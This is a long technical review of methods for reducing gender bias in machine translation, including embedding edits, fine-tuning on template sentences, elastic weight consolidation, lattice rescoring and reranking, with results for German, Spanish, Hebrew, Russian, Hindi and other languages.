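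Counting masculine and feminine samples reveals the problem immediately. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues take a related approach with GRAPE, a probability-based metric for occupation words of ambiguous gender. They argue that a single masculine or feminine translation of such a word need not be biased, but a consistent pattern over many translations can be.

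### What a cutoff of 0.2 removes

The samples reflect only part of the models' probability distributions, because the sampling excluded tokens with a probability below 20%. This left at most five possible tokens at each position, compared with up to 50 under the 2% cutoff that Cheng and Vlachos used.

The mechanic with "they" was translated as masculine in all 128 Spanish samples before and after the edit. The feminine form could have had any probability from zero to just under 20%, so the edit may have changed that probability without affecting the samples.

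The cutoff can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the Ukrainian model chooses between only two endings for "mechanic". Once the feminine ending's probability passed 80%, the cutoff would exclude the masculine one, and every sample would be feminine. With "she", the change from 72 to 128 feminine samples could therefore reflect a rise in probability from 56% to only 81%. With "they", the feminine form must still have gone from below 20% to above 80%, a shift of at least 2.8 in log-odds, compared with 0.4 for the Spanish change with "she".

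Entropy jumps at the cutoff in the same way. If two wordings have probabilities of 78% and 22%, the Shannon entropy of the choice is 0.53. If the edit moves them to 82% and 18%, the second wording disappears from the samples and the entropy drops to zero. Many small shifts like this could explain why S3E fell by up to 42% in models whose log probabilities for the human translations hardly changed. Repeating the measurement with a cutoff of 2% or no cutoff would test this, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues report only one setting.

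### The similarity exponent and the COMET groups

S3E also depends on the exponent *e*^α. Cheng and Vlachos chose α from the whole numbers between −1 and 10 using a validation set, and reported results on separate test data. Staliūnaitė and colleagues fitted α to the parser's gender labels and do not mention using a separate dataset to do so. This fitting produces some of the agreement between S3E and noun gender, which makes it more striking that the two measures disagree about the effect of debiasing.

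Different models and languages probably have different exponents. The same French human translations have an average surprisal of 9.18 with OPUS-MT and 186.42 with M2M100. Raising α by one multiplies the exponent by 2.7 and the surprisal by roughly as much, so the gap corresponds to about three steps. Entropies from different models are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing OPUS-MT before and after debiasing is safer, since the two versions' surprisals differ by at most 3% in each language. The two versions almost certainly share an exponent, so the tuning is unlikely to have caused the fall in entropy.

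Staliūnaitė and colleagues also divided the 100 human-translated sentences into three groups by the COMET score of the model's translation. In Ukrainian, the debiased model had notably higher entropy than the original on the ambiguous sentences with the best translations, which they count as an improvement. They suggest that the Ukrainian model had less training data and is therefore less stable, but responds better to debiasing where its translations are good.

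About 35 ambiguous sentences, split into three groups, are weak evidence for this conclusion. COMET may also affect which group a sentence falls into. Staliūnaitė and colleagues acknowledge that it could have a gender bias, like the one Zaranis and colleagues found in quality estimators. To limit the problem, they compared the outputs with human translations. For ambiguous sentences, they used the masculine or feminine reference, whichever gave the higher score. This should help, but it does not remove any gender preference in the metric itself.

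### Two null results in Russian

Russian is the only language in which both studies tested an edit on anti-stereotypical WinoMT sentences, and accuracy barely changed in either. It rose from 41.0% to 41.2% in the earlier study (about three sentences) and from 33.3% to 33.4% in the later one (about two sentences). Both studies used OPUS-MT, but their starting accuracies differ by almost eight percentage points, perhaps because they used different versions of the model, different ways of choosing translations or different tools for identifying gender. The lack of improvement does not seem to depend on these differences.

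Iluz and colleagues' explanation does not fit the later result well. They attributed the small effect to Russian case endings, which leave fewer occupations as single tokens. But an edit at the encoder input changes the vectors of English words such as "mechanic", and Russian endings do not affect how a tokenizer splits those words.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe a feature of Russian that may matter more. Speakers often use a masculine noun for a woman's occupation even if a feminine one exists. The usual word for a doctor of either sex is the masculine *vrach*, and the feminine *vrachikha* is considered rude. The verb can be feminine while the noun stays masculine. If the training data rarely contain the feminine noun, making the English word "doctor" more neutral will not lead the model to write it. A test that checks only the noun will then record an error both before and after the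 edit.

Some Russian translations scored as errors on WinoMT are therefore ordinary usage. Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a list of such nouns to the dataset and found significantly lower entropy for sentences that contain them. They do not report accuracy without these nouns or accuracy on the gender of the verb. Either figure would help show whether the edit failed in Russian or changed a part of the sentence that WinoMT does not test.

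## Fine-tuning on a few hundred gender-balanced sentences

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, including those that link a pronoun to a noun, whereas hard debiasing changes only the vectors of selected words. In 2020, Saunders and Byrne reduced gender bias in a translation model by fine-tuning it instead of retraining it, which to their knowledge no one had done before. Fine-tuning on their best dataset, which had 388 short sentences, raised gender accuracy by 14 to 19 points in three languages.

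### One template and 194 occupations

Developers often adapt a general translation model to a specialised domain, such as medicine, by fine-tuning it on a small set of texts from that domain. Saunders and Byrne treated gender balance as such a domain. They used the template "The [profession] finished [his|her] work" to write two sentences for each of 194 occupations from US labour statistics, one with "his" and one with "her". They dropped adjectives for the field of work, so industrial and locomotive engineers both became "engineer". They used a translation system to draft the German, Spanish and Hebrew versions and checked these by hand.

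Each sentence mentions only one person, so, unlike in WinoMT, the model never has to work out whom "his" or "her" refers to. Saunders and Byrne expected that more complex sentences might raise the scores further, but these would be harder to write for each new language.

Many of the 194 occupations also appear in WinoMT, so a model could improve its score just by learning words such as *Entwicklerin*, "female developer". A no-overlap version of the dataset controls for this. It leaves out every sentence with a WinoMT occupation, which reduces the set to 216 sentences, and adds 172 sentences like "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388.

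### Swapping genders in the training data

The obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to correct the imbalance in the original training data. Counterfactual data augmentation takes each sentence with a gendered word and adds a copy with the opposite gender. In English this mostly means replacing words on a fixed list, such as "he" with "she" and "man" with "woman". In German or Hebrew, every word that agrees in gender with the person has to change too, and the changes have to apply to the same person as in the English sentence.

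Saunders and Byrne avoided this problem with forward translation, in which they swapped the gendered words in the English sentences and had the original model translate the result. They compared four datasets. The first was the training sentences that contained gendered words, unswapped and with their human translations, about 2.1 million pairs for German. The second paired the same English sentences with machine translations. The third paired the swapped English sentences with machine translations, and the fourth, the balanced set, combined the first and third.

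| Fine-tuning data | German accuracy (%) | Spanish accuracy (%) | Hebrew accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Unswapped, human translations | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Unswapped, machine translations | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
| Swapped, machine translations | 63.0 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| Balanced | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |

The balanced set raised accuracy by 3.9 points in German and 3.2 in Spanish but lowered it by three points in Hebrew. The Spanish gain is not evidence that swapping helps, because the unswapped sentences worked just as well.

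The second dataset shows that the problem in Hebrew came from using machine translations. Replacing the human translations with them lowered the score by 4.9 points before any genders were swapped, and swapping then changed it by only 0.6. The Hebrew model had been trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, and it was now being trained on its own errors. If it translates "The engineer said she was tired" with a masculine engineer, the new training pair trains it to match "she" with a masculine noun. After training on the balanced set, all three models still produced at least 2.7 masculine forms for each feminine one.

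Fine-tuning on ordinary gendered sentences also increased the models' gender stereotyping. With the unswapped human translations, ΔS rose from 13.4 to 15.6 in German, from 2.0 to 10.8 in Spanish and from 26.4 to 31.7 in Hebrew.

### Larger gains from the handcrafted set

Fine-tuning on the 388 handcrafted sentences took minutes on one GPU, compared with several hours for the swapped data. Saunders and Byrne normally stopped when BLEU on a validation set had fallen by 5%. They also trained one version until it had approximately converged, and another with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for limiting damage to general translation quality.

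| Fine-tuning on handcrafted data | German accuracy (%) | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy (%) | Hebrew BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 42.7 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 23.8 |
| No-overlap set | 71.2 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 23.1 |
| Full set | 78.3 | 40.8 | 68.6 | 26.7 | 65.7 | 22.9 |
| Full set, to convergence | 85.3 | 36.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 | 72.6 | 22.5 |
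| Full set with EWC | 74.2 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 27.2 | 65.2 | 23.3 |

The full set did far better than the swapped data in every language. The no-overlap set kept 61% of the gain in German and 76% in Spanish, but only 36% in Hebrew. Most of the improvement in German and Spanish therefore carried over to occupations that were not in the fine-tuning data. In Hebrew, most of it seems to have come from learning the specific occupation words in that data, which is plausible for a model with so little training data.

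### Catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

German accuracy reached 85.3% at convergence, but BLEU fell from 42.7 to 36.5 because of catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to fit the new sentences, but the model also uses many of those weights to translate everything else. When every fine-tuning sentence ends in "finished his work" or "finished her work", nothing in the data preserves the model's other abilities.

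Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed EWC to protect the weights that matter most for the old task. Saunders and Byrne used it in this form:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{B})^2$$

- *L*(θ) is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the correct translations in the new dataset.
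- θ<sub>j</sub> is the current value of weight *j*, and θ<sub>j</sub><sup>B</sup> is its value in the original, biased model.
- *F*<sub>j</sub> is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how much the old task depends on it.
- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Near a minimum of the old loss, *F*<sub>j</sub> equals the second derivative, so it is large when a small change to the weight would make the model much worse at the old task.

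The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If *A* is the old data and *B* the new, the most probable weights given both are those that maximise

$$\log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A)$$

The first term is the negative of the new loss. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the old weights, where *F*<sub>j</sub> is the inverse of the variance of weight *j*. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, divided by the variance. This produces the squared penalty. (The original formula has λ/2 where Saunders and Byrne have λ, which only changes the scale of λ.)

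Suppose two weights both start at 1, and the loss on the new data is (θ − 2)² for each, which alone would move them to 2. If λ*F* is 0.1 for the first weight, the total loss is lowest at 1.91, so the weight moves almost all the way. If λ*F* is 9 for the second, it stops at 1.10. A penalty that treated all weights alike would hold both back equally. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried one on a series of image-recognition tasks, the network kept more of its accuracy on the first task but could not learn the next one properly.

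Compared with fine-tuning without it, EWC reduced the BLEU loss from 1.9 to 0.5 points in German, from 1.1 to 0.6 in Spanish and from 0.9 to 0.5 in Hebrew. It also lowered gender accuracy, by 4.1 points in German and by less than a point in the other two languages. This is a good compromise, especially in Spanish and Hebrew.

Estimating *F* for EWC requires samples of the original training data, which someone who downloads a trained model may not have. It is also unclear how Saunders and Byrne chose λ. They mention only validation BLEU when describing the method, but in their results section they say they balanced BLEU against WinoMT accuracy. If they did use WinoMT, they tuned the method partly on the benchmark used to evaluate it, and the reported accuracies are slightly too high.

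### Better use of the pronoun or more feminine forms

The original models produced far too many masculine forms, so a shift towards feminine ones could raise accuracy even if the models had learned nothing about pronouns. With the full set, the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs fell sharply, from 3.4 to 1.3 in German, from 6.3 to 1.9 in Spanish and from 2.2 to 0.9 in Hebrew. Some models overshot after training to convergence, with a ΔG of −3.2 in German and −4.2 in Hebrew, meaning that F1 scores were higher for women than for men.

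However, a model that ignored the pronoun would get about half the people right on WinoMT whatever its ratio, because the test has almost equal numbers of men and women. An accuracy of 78% is possible only if the pronoun influences the translation. Fine-tuning may have increased that influence, or it may only have weakened a masculine default that had been masking it. In the second case, the models should have become less accurate for men.

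The figures below are rough estimates based on the published accuracies and ratios. They assume that every translation has either a masculine or a feminine form, and that people with neutral pronouns are translated as masculine as often as everyone else. The estimates match the published ΔG values to within three points.

| Estimated share with the correct gender (%) | Original | No-overlap set | Full set |
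|---|---|---|---|
| German, men | 91 | 89 | 90 |
| German, women | 37 | 63 | 77 |
| Spanish, men | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Spanish, women | 17 | 48 | 58 |
| Hebrew, men | 73 | 55 | 67 |
| Hebrew, women | 36 | 66 | 73 |

In German and Spanish, accuracy for women rose by about 40 points and accuracy for men hardly changed. A weaker masculine default could not produce this result alone. In terms of the earlier log-odds illustration, the cue must also have become stronger, so that the two changes add up for "she" and roughly cancel out for "he". In Hebrew, by contrast, the model fine-tuned on the no-overlap set got about 550 more women right and about 340 more men wrong, so the five-point gain in accuracy came largely from producing more feminine forms for both women and men.

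The Spanish ΔS is harder to interpret. It fell from 2.0 to −8.7 with the full set and to −10.3 with the no-overlap set, so the fine-tuned models did better on people whose gender goes against the stereotype. Saunders and Byrne do not explain the negative values. One possible reason is that their Spanish training data, United Nations documents, link jobs with gender differently from the US labour statistics the test is based on. In UN texts, for instance, a secretary is often the *Secretario General*.

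The template sentences are probably not the cause. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, fine-tuned a different English-Spanish model on the same 388 sentences with the same Spanish translations. That model's ΔS fell from 17.9 to 12.0 but stayed positive.

### The other person in the sentence

Even a model that relies on the pronoun may apply its gender to the wrong person. WinoMT checks only the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, so a model that gave everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender would get a perfect score.

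Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, extended the test to the second person mentioned in each sentence. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the developer is a woman and nothing indicates the designer's gender. They counted how often the designer's gender in the translation matched the pronoun. Some matches are inevitable, so they looked at how much the match rate changed from the original model's. That change should be close to zero.

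After fine-tuning on template sentences without WinoMT occupations, gender accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to rose by 22.2 points in German and 16.7 in Spanish. The other person's gender should not have been affected, but its matches with the pronoun rose by 27.4 and 29.7 points. It then matched the pronoun more often than the gender of the person the pronoun refers to. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the models learned to apply the pronoun's gender to the first person mentioned in the sentence. The only person in a template sentence always comes first, and the other person comes first in about two-thirds of WinoMT sentences.

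They then tried to correct this with new training sentences, in which a tag after an occupation gives its gender. The table shows four of the datasets. In all cases, the fine-tuned model chose among differently gendered versions of the original model's translation. This rescoring keeps BLEU almost unchanged.

| Fine-tuning data | German accuracy (%) | German, change for other person (points) | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish, change for other person (points) |
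|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 82.3 | +27.4 | 66.3 | +29.7 |
| One tagged person, "his" or "her" | 81.7 | +26.6 | 69.0 | +26.4 |
| One tagged person, no pronoun | 84.1 | +24.2 | 70.9 | +13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | +1.1 | 80.6 | +0.3 |

Putting a gender tag directly after the word it applied to did not stop the gender from spreading to other words. Only fine-tuning on sentences with two people stopped it, such as one in which a female trainer and a male choreographer "finished the work". In Spanish, these sentences also led to by far the highest accuracy.

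The improvement depends on tags at translation time because the translation model learned to follow tags, not to interpret pronouns. Without tags in the test sentences, the model trained on pairs of people scored 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly below the original model, because its fine-tuning sentences about occupations had no gendered pronouns to learn from. When a separate language model, RoBERTa, predicted which person the pronoun referred to and added the tags automatically, accuracy was 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish, and the change for the other person was 3.7 and 6.4 points. RoBERTa's predictions were right in 84% of sentences.

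Translation models are generally weak at coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) measured how often the word for a person and the pronoun referring to that person had the same gender in translation. On WinoMT, the genders matched in 49.8% of OPUS-MT's translations into Russian and up to 68.2% into German. Programs built for coreference resolution found the right person in 77% to 84% of the English sentences. Yehudai and colleagues point out that a model with low bias isn't necessarily good at coreference, because one that assigned genders at random would be unbiased. Fine-tuning on texts that require many coreference decisions improved the translation models, but the 388 template sentences require none.

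The same side effect appeared in commercial software. Olsen (2021), in *Reducing gender bias in Neural MT with fine-tuning*, applied the method to German and Spanish engines at the translation company RWS. BLEU on the company's own test sets did not change, gender accuracy rose, and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences more than halved. But translations that made both people women doubled in German and became more than six times as common in Spanish, while every other combination of genders became less common. In "The farmer ran faster than the tailor because she was in shape", both engines made both people men before fine-tuning and women afterwards.

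Olsen writes that there is no right or wrong choice of gender for the tailor, since a human translator would also have to guess. That is true of any single sentence, but over many sentences the tailor's gender in the translation now depends on a pronoun that refers to somebody else.

### Replications with other languages and data

Fine-tuning improved accuracy again in a later study, but the scores were lower than in 2020. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) repeated the method in combination with rescoring and got 79.4% in German, 62.2% in Spanish and 53.1% in Hebrew, compared with the best comparable 2020 scores of 81.7%, 68.4% and 63.8%. They attribute the differences to training settings or to updates of WinoMT. The original Hebrew model also scored lower, at 47.5%, so the gain in Hebrew was 5.6 points, compared with 12.5 in 2020.

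Naik and colleagues provide the fullest independent test, with models trained on 35 to 135 million sentence pairs. They also translated the 388 sentences into French and Italian. As a simpler alternative to EWC, they mixed in 200 to 500 random sentences from the original training data. They improved the swapped data by keeping the human translation and using a grammar-based program to change the gender of the occupation and the words that agree with it, rather than translating the swapped English sentences by machine. Their BLEU scores are averages over two to four news test sets.

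| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish BLEU | French accuracy (%) | French BLEU | Italian accuracy (%) | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 36.4 | 53.5 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| 388 template sentences | 76.8 | 35.9 | 78.2 | 34.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 |
| Template and random sentences | 75.9 | 36.3 | 72.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 34.9 |
| Human translations, gender changed | 77.2 | 36.3 | 70.6 | 34.9 | 57.3 | 34.6 |

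Fine-tuning on the template sentences raised accuracy by 16 to 25 points. It helped on both halves of WinoMT, whereas it was unclear whether the embedding edits did. In French, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 92.2% on stereotypical sentences and from 41.4% to 76.1% on anti-stereotypical ones.

A few hundred random sentences restored most or all of the lost BLEU but lowered accuracy by about one point in Spanish and Italian and by six in French. Naik and colleagues recommend this method over EWC because it requires no change to the training procedure. But they did not run EWC on their own models, so it is unclear which method gives the better compromise.

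Naik and colleagues' swapped data worked about as well as the template sentences in Spanish and Italian, with only 413 pairs in Spanish and about 1,000 in the other languages. Counterfactual data can therefore be effective, and the poor results in 2020 probably had more to do with biased machine translations than with the counterfactual data itself. Naik and colleagues also tried forward translation in early tests and found it worse, possibly because of the same bias.

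Even the better data introduced a new error in French. The program sometimes changed "he" to "she" in the English sentence but left *il* ("he") in the translation, and the models learned to copy this mismatch. The model trained on all the data translated "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car" with a female hairdresser, a female driver and the pronoun *il*. WinoMT counts this as correct because it checks only the driver's gender. Models trained on the template sentences did not make this pronoun error, but they also translated both people as women. Naik and colleagues often saw this in all three languages.

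A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have little effect. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, collected 54,000 English-Spanish sentences from Wikipedia biographies, half about women. Fine-tuning on these together with all the original data worked best, raising overall accuracy from 46.6% to 49.8%. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.3% on stereotypical sentences, but only from 44.3% to 44.5% on anti-stereotypical ones. The women in the biographies may not have the same jobs as the men. In the template set, each occupation appears once with each gender, so the occupation does not indicate gender and the model has to use "his" or "her".

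### Newer models

Zahraei and Emami (2025) used a different task and model in *Translate With Care*. They fine-tuned mBART-50, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, to translate into English from languages without grammatical gender, such as Turkish and Persian. They expanded 1,810 sentences to 5,430 by rearranging them. The fine-tuned model got 87.6% of pronouns right, compared with 16.1% for the original model on the whole dataset.

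Much of that gain reflects the test's convention of using "one" when a pronoun could refer to either a man or a woman, as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." This is the only accepted answer in about 60% of the sentences, and models that have not been shown the rule almost never use "one" this way. GPT-4 got 89.3% of the sentences with a clear answer right, but only 36.0% overall. Fine-tuning also improved mBART-50 on the clear sentences, from 40.2% to slightly below GPT-4's level. Zahraei and Emami did nothing specific to preserve general quality, and BLEU and COMET fell on ordinary text, with COMET down in all six languages.

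*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) tested EWC in the opposite situation, where training on ordinary translations could weaken a model's control over gender. The study fine-tuned a current type of model, the language model Llama 3.1 8B, on a million ordinary translation pairs and checked what it forgot, including how to follow an instruction to use the opposite gender from the one in the source sentence. With Spanish training data, general abilities such as mathematics and coding fell by 1.7 points with EWC and 11.0 without it, but EWC did little to preserve control over gender.

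Scholz and colleagues suggest that ordinary translation training constantly changes the weights behind gender control but hardly affects those behind mathematics. They did not measure changes to individual weights, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer who debiases a model and later fine-tunes it on ordinary translations could lose the improvement, and EWC might not prevent this.

Mixing in 800 examples of the gender task worked much better. Accuracy on that task was 77.9%, compared with 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the examples used the same instructions as the test. When Scholz and colleagues reworded the instructions in a mixture of gender and formality examples, the average score for controlling gender, formality and length fell from 67.0% to 33.7%, almost the same as with no such examples.

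## Rescoring and correcting translations without retraining the model

Saunders and Byrne's fine-tuned models got more genders right, but the rest of their translations got worse. In lattice rescoring, the original model writes the translation and the fine-tuned model only selects its gendered forms. Other methods need no second model and select or correct translations using a program that detects gender cues.

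### How lattice rescoring works

The original, biased model first translates the sentence as usual. A program then looks up each word of the translation in an inflection list, which gives the word's other gender forms, and builds a lattice. This is a compact graph in which every path is one version of the translation. If five words have two forms each, the lattice has 32 paths. Finally, the debiased model searches the lattice for the path to which it gives the highest probability:

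$$y_{LR} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y \in P(y_B)} \; p_{DB}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y*<sub>B</sub> is the biased translation, *P*(*y*<sub>B</sub>) is the set of its gender variants and *p*<sub>DB</sub> is the debiased model's probability.

Saunders and Byrne made the German list from every word in their training data and the Spanish and Hebrew lists from the vocabulary of film subtitles. They generated the other gender forms with morphological analysers in German and Spanish, and with a small set of gendered suffixes in Hebrew. Some of the generated forms are not real words, but the debiased model should give these a low probability.

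For example, the original model might start its translation of "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy" with *Der Arzt*. The lattice has four paths for these two words. The probabilities below are invented.

| Opening | Original model (%) | Debiased model (%) | In the lattice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Der Arzt* | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| *Die Ärztin* | 15 | 35 | Yes |
| *Der Ärztin* or *Die Arzt* | under 1 | under 1 | Yes |
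| A clumsy wording | 1 | 40 | No |

Without the lattice, the debiased model would produce the clumsy wording, which fine-tuning on a few hundred similar sentences has made more likely. The lattice limits it to the first four openings, and it selects *Die Ärztin*.

### When a shift in probability changes the translation

The log-odds of *Die Ärztin* against *Der Arzt* rise from −1.39 in the original model to 0.56 in the debiased one. The candidates here differ only in gender, so the sign of the log probability difference (Δlog prob) determines which one the reader sees, and the translation changes from *Der Arzt* to *Die Ärztin*. In ordinary translation, a change of sign would not be enough to change the output, because other wordings compete with both versions.

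Rescoring therefore uses contrastive scoring to produce translations. It also avoids the problem that human translations can be improbable under the model, because both versions come from a machine translation and one of them is the output.

The hard-debiased OPUS-MT models would probably be poor at rescoring. Debiasing hardly changed their average log probability differences, so they would mostly pick the same versions as the unedited models.

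### Results in German, Spanish and Hebrew

Saunders and Byrne got the best results when they rescored with the model they had fine-tuned to convergence.

| Division of work | German accuracy (%) | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy (%) | Hebrew BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 60.1 | 42.7 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 85.3 | 36.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 | 72.6 | 22.5 |
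| Original writes, fine-tuned chooses | 81.7 | 42.5 | 68.4 | 27.7 | 63.8 | 23.6 |

Rescoring kept 85% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy gain in German, 82% in Spanish and 58% in Hebrew, and BLEU fell by no more than 0.2 points. In German, ΔS dropped from 13.4 to 1.5, better than the fine-tuned model's 6.3 alone. Rescoring with the model fine-tuned without any WinoMT occupations worked less well, but it still raised German accuracy to 68.3% and left BLEU at 42.7.

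The lattice also contains the gendered forms of the words for the other person in the sentence, so rescoring can reproduce the fine-tuned model's tendency to give both people the pronoun's gender.

### Why Hebrew gained least

Saunders and Byrne blame the original Hebrew model, which was trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs. Rescoring can change a word's gender but cannot replace a wrong word. If the original model mistranslates "carpenter", the lattice does not contain the correct Hebrew word in either gender.

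A comparison in Hebrew supports them. The fine-tuning set without WinoMT occupations could not teach the Hebrew model the missing job names, so the model had no new vocabulary to lose in rescoring. It scored 56.5% when it translated alone and 56.2% when it only chose the gender. Rescoring therefore kept nearly all of the small gain.

The results for commercial systems suggest a different cause. Saunders and Byrne used the same fine-tuned models to rescore the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four companies in 2019. They needed only the translated text, not the companies' models or training data.

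| Source of the translation | German accuracy (%) | Spanish accuracy (%) | Hebrew accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |
| Saunders and Byrne's original model | 60.1 → 81.7 | 49.6 → 68.4 | 51.3 → 63.8 |

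In German, the gap between the best and worst commercial systems shrank from 25.5 points to 3.6. Saunders and Byrne conclude that the inflection list and the rescoring model limit the final score more than the translation's bias does.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their account of Hebrew. The companies' systems were presumably trained on far more than 185,000 sentence pairs and covered more names of occupations, yet their rescored Hebrew translations were no better than those of the small model. A short list of suffixes probably misses many Hebrew gender forms, which would limit all five systems equally. Both causes may contribute, but a stronger original model alone would not have solved the problem.

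### Picking from the model's own candidates

In *First the Worst*, Saunders and colleagues looked at whether the candidates that beam search normally discards used the right gender. Their reranker finds the pronoun in the English sentence and the person it refers to, then uses *fast_align* to locate that person in each candidate. A candidate gets a point for every aligned word whose gender matches the pronoun's. The reranker picks the candidate with the most points and uses the original model's probability to break ties.

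Candidate translations from an ordinary search often differ from one another, but not in the relevant gender. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", the four best German translations all had a masculine broker, *der Makler*. They differed in the word for "client" and the pronoun. Saunders and colleagues therefore added a second search, restricted to gender variants of the most probable translation, and used the same model to choose among them. The four candidates from this search included *Die Maklerin rief den Kunden an*, with a female broker and a male client, which the reranker selected.

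In the table, "available" is the accuracy when the reranker is given the correct answer from WinoMT's annotations. It estimates how often the list contained a correctly gendered candidate. "Chosen" is the accuracy when the language model RoBERTa predicts whom the pronoun refers to.

| Candidate list | German, available (%) | German, chosen (%) | Spanish, available (%) | Spanish, chosen (%) | Hebrew, available (%) | Hebrew, chosen (%) |
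|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary candidates | 66.5 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| 20 ordinary candidates | 74.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| 4 gender variants | 77.9 | 76.4 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| 20 gender variants | 84.2 | 81.8 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 62.8 |

Without reranking, the most probable of four ordinary candidates was right in 60.1% of German, 47.8% of Spanish and 47.5% of Hebrew sentences. The four candidates included a correction for only about one in six German errors. Twenty gender variants included one for about 60% of the errors in German and a third in Spanish and Hebrew. The largest improvement came between four and eight candidates, and the gains tapered off after 12.

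A longer list of candidates does not help by itself. When Saunders and colleagues kept 20 ordinary candidates but still took the most probable, accuracy fell slightly in all three languages. The problem was that the models gave the masculine version a higher probability, not that the search had missed a more probable feminine one.

Reranking overrides that preference without changing it. German accuracy rose by almost 22 points although the model's probabilities stayed the same, and BLEU on the general test set fell only from 42.7 to 42.6. By contrast, hard debiasing of the OPUS-MT models clearly changed some measures of the output distribution but barely changed accuracy.

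Reranking reached 81.8% accuracy in German, matching the best result from lattice rescoring without using a fine-tuned model. The two methods can be combined. With lists of 20 candidates, reranking the rescored translations raised Spanish accuracy to 73.9%, ten points above reranking alone. In Hebrew, the combination scored 62.9%, against 62.8% for reranking alone. Reranking needs the model's candidate list, so unlike lattice rescoring, it cannot correct the output of a commercial system that returns a single translation.

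### The cost of relying on detectors

Replacing the annotations with RoBERTa's predictions lowered the score by less than three points in every row but one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the sentences RoBERTa gets wrong are also hard for the translation model, which would mistranslate them even with the right label. Many wrong predictions may also be harmless, because when RoBERTa links "he" to the wrong person, the translation usually makes both people masculine anyway.

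The scores are also less reliable because the reranker and the WinoMT evaluation both use *fast_align* and a morphological analyser, so an error these tools make in reranking can recur in the evaluation. For example, the gender variants include faulty German such as *die Fahrer* for a single driver, which combines a feminine or plural article with a masculine noun. A script that read the article would count this driver as a woman. Such cases may account for some of the measured improvement, and only human readers could tell how much.

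### Hindi sentences that hide the gender

An inflection list helps only if the sentence has a word that can show the person's gender. Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, studied fluent translations that have no such word. In the Hindi for "She completed the project", *usne project pura kiya*, the verb agrees with the masculine "project" and the pronoun is the same for a man and a woman. The sentence is grammatical, but the reader cannot tell that a woman completed the project. Swapping the gender of individual words would not restore that information.

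Savi and colleagues tested two rerankers on 15,750 sentences with a clear "he", "she" or similar cue. Both choose among five translations by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The first looks for a sentence structure that shows gender, using the score

$$S(y) = 0.35\,Q(y) + G(x,y) - 0.35\,E(y)$$

*Q* is a rough check of translation quality, *G* rewards keeping a gender cue, and *E* penalises constructions that hide gender. For "She started working as a social worker in 2020", reranking replaced a verb phrase that agreed with the object with one ending in the feminine *hui*. The second reranker uses different prompts for different kinds of sentence and may add a word such as *mahila* ("woman") or *purush* ("man").

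| Method | Gender preserved, automatic label (%) | Gender preserved, human label | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no reranking | 11.1 | 10.3% | 4.36 |
| Choosing another structure | 30.2 | up 8.3 points | almost unchanged |
| Adding a gendered word | 54.5 | 81.3% | 3.37 |

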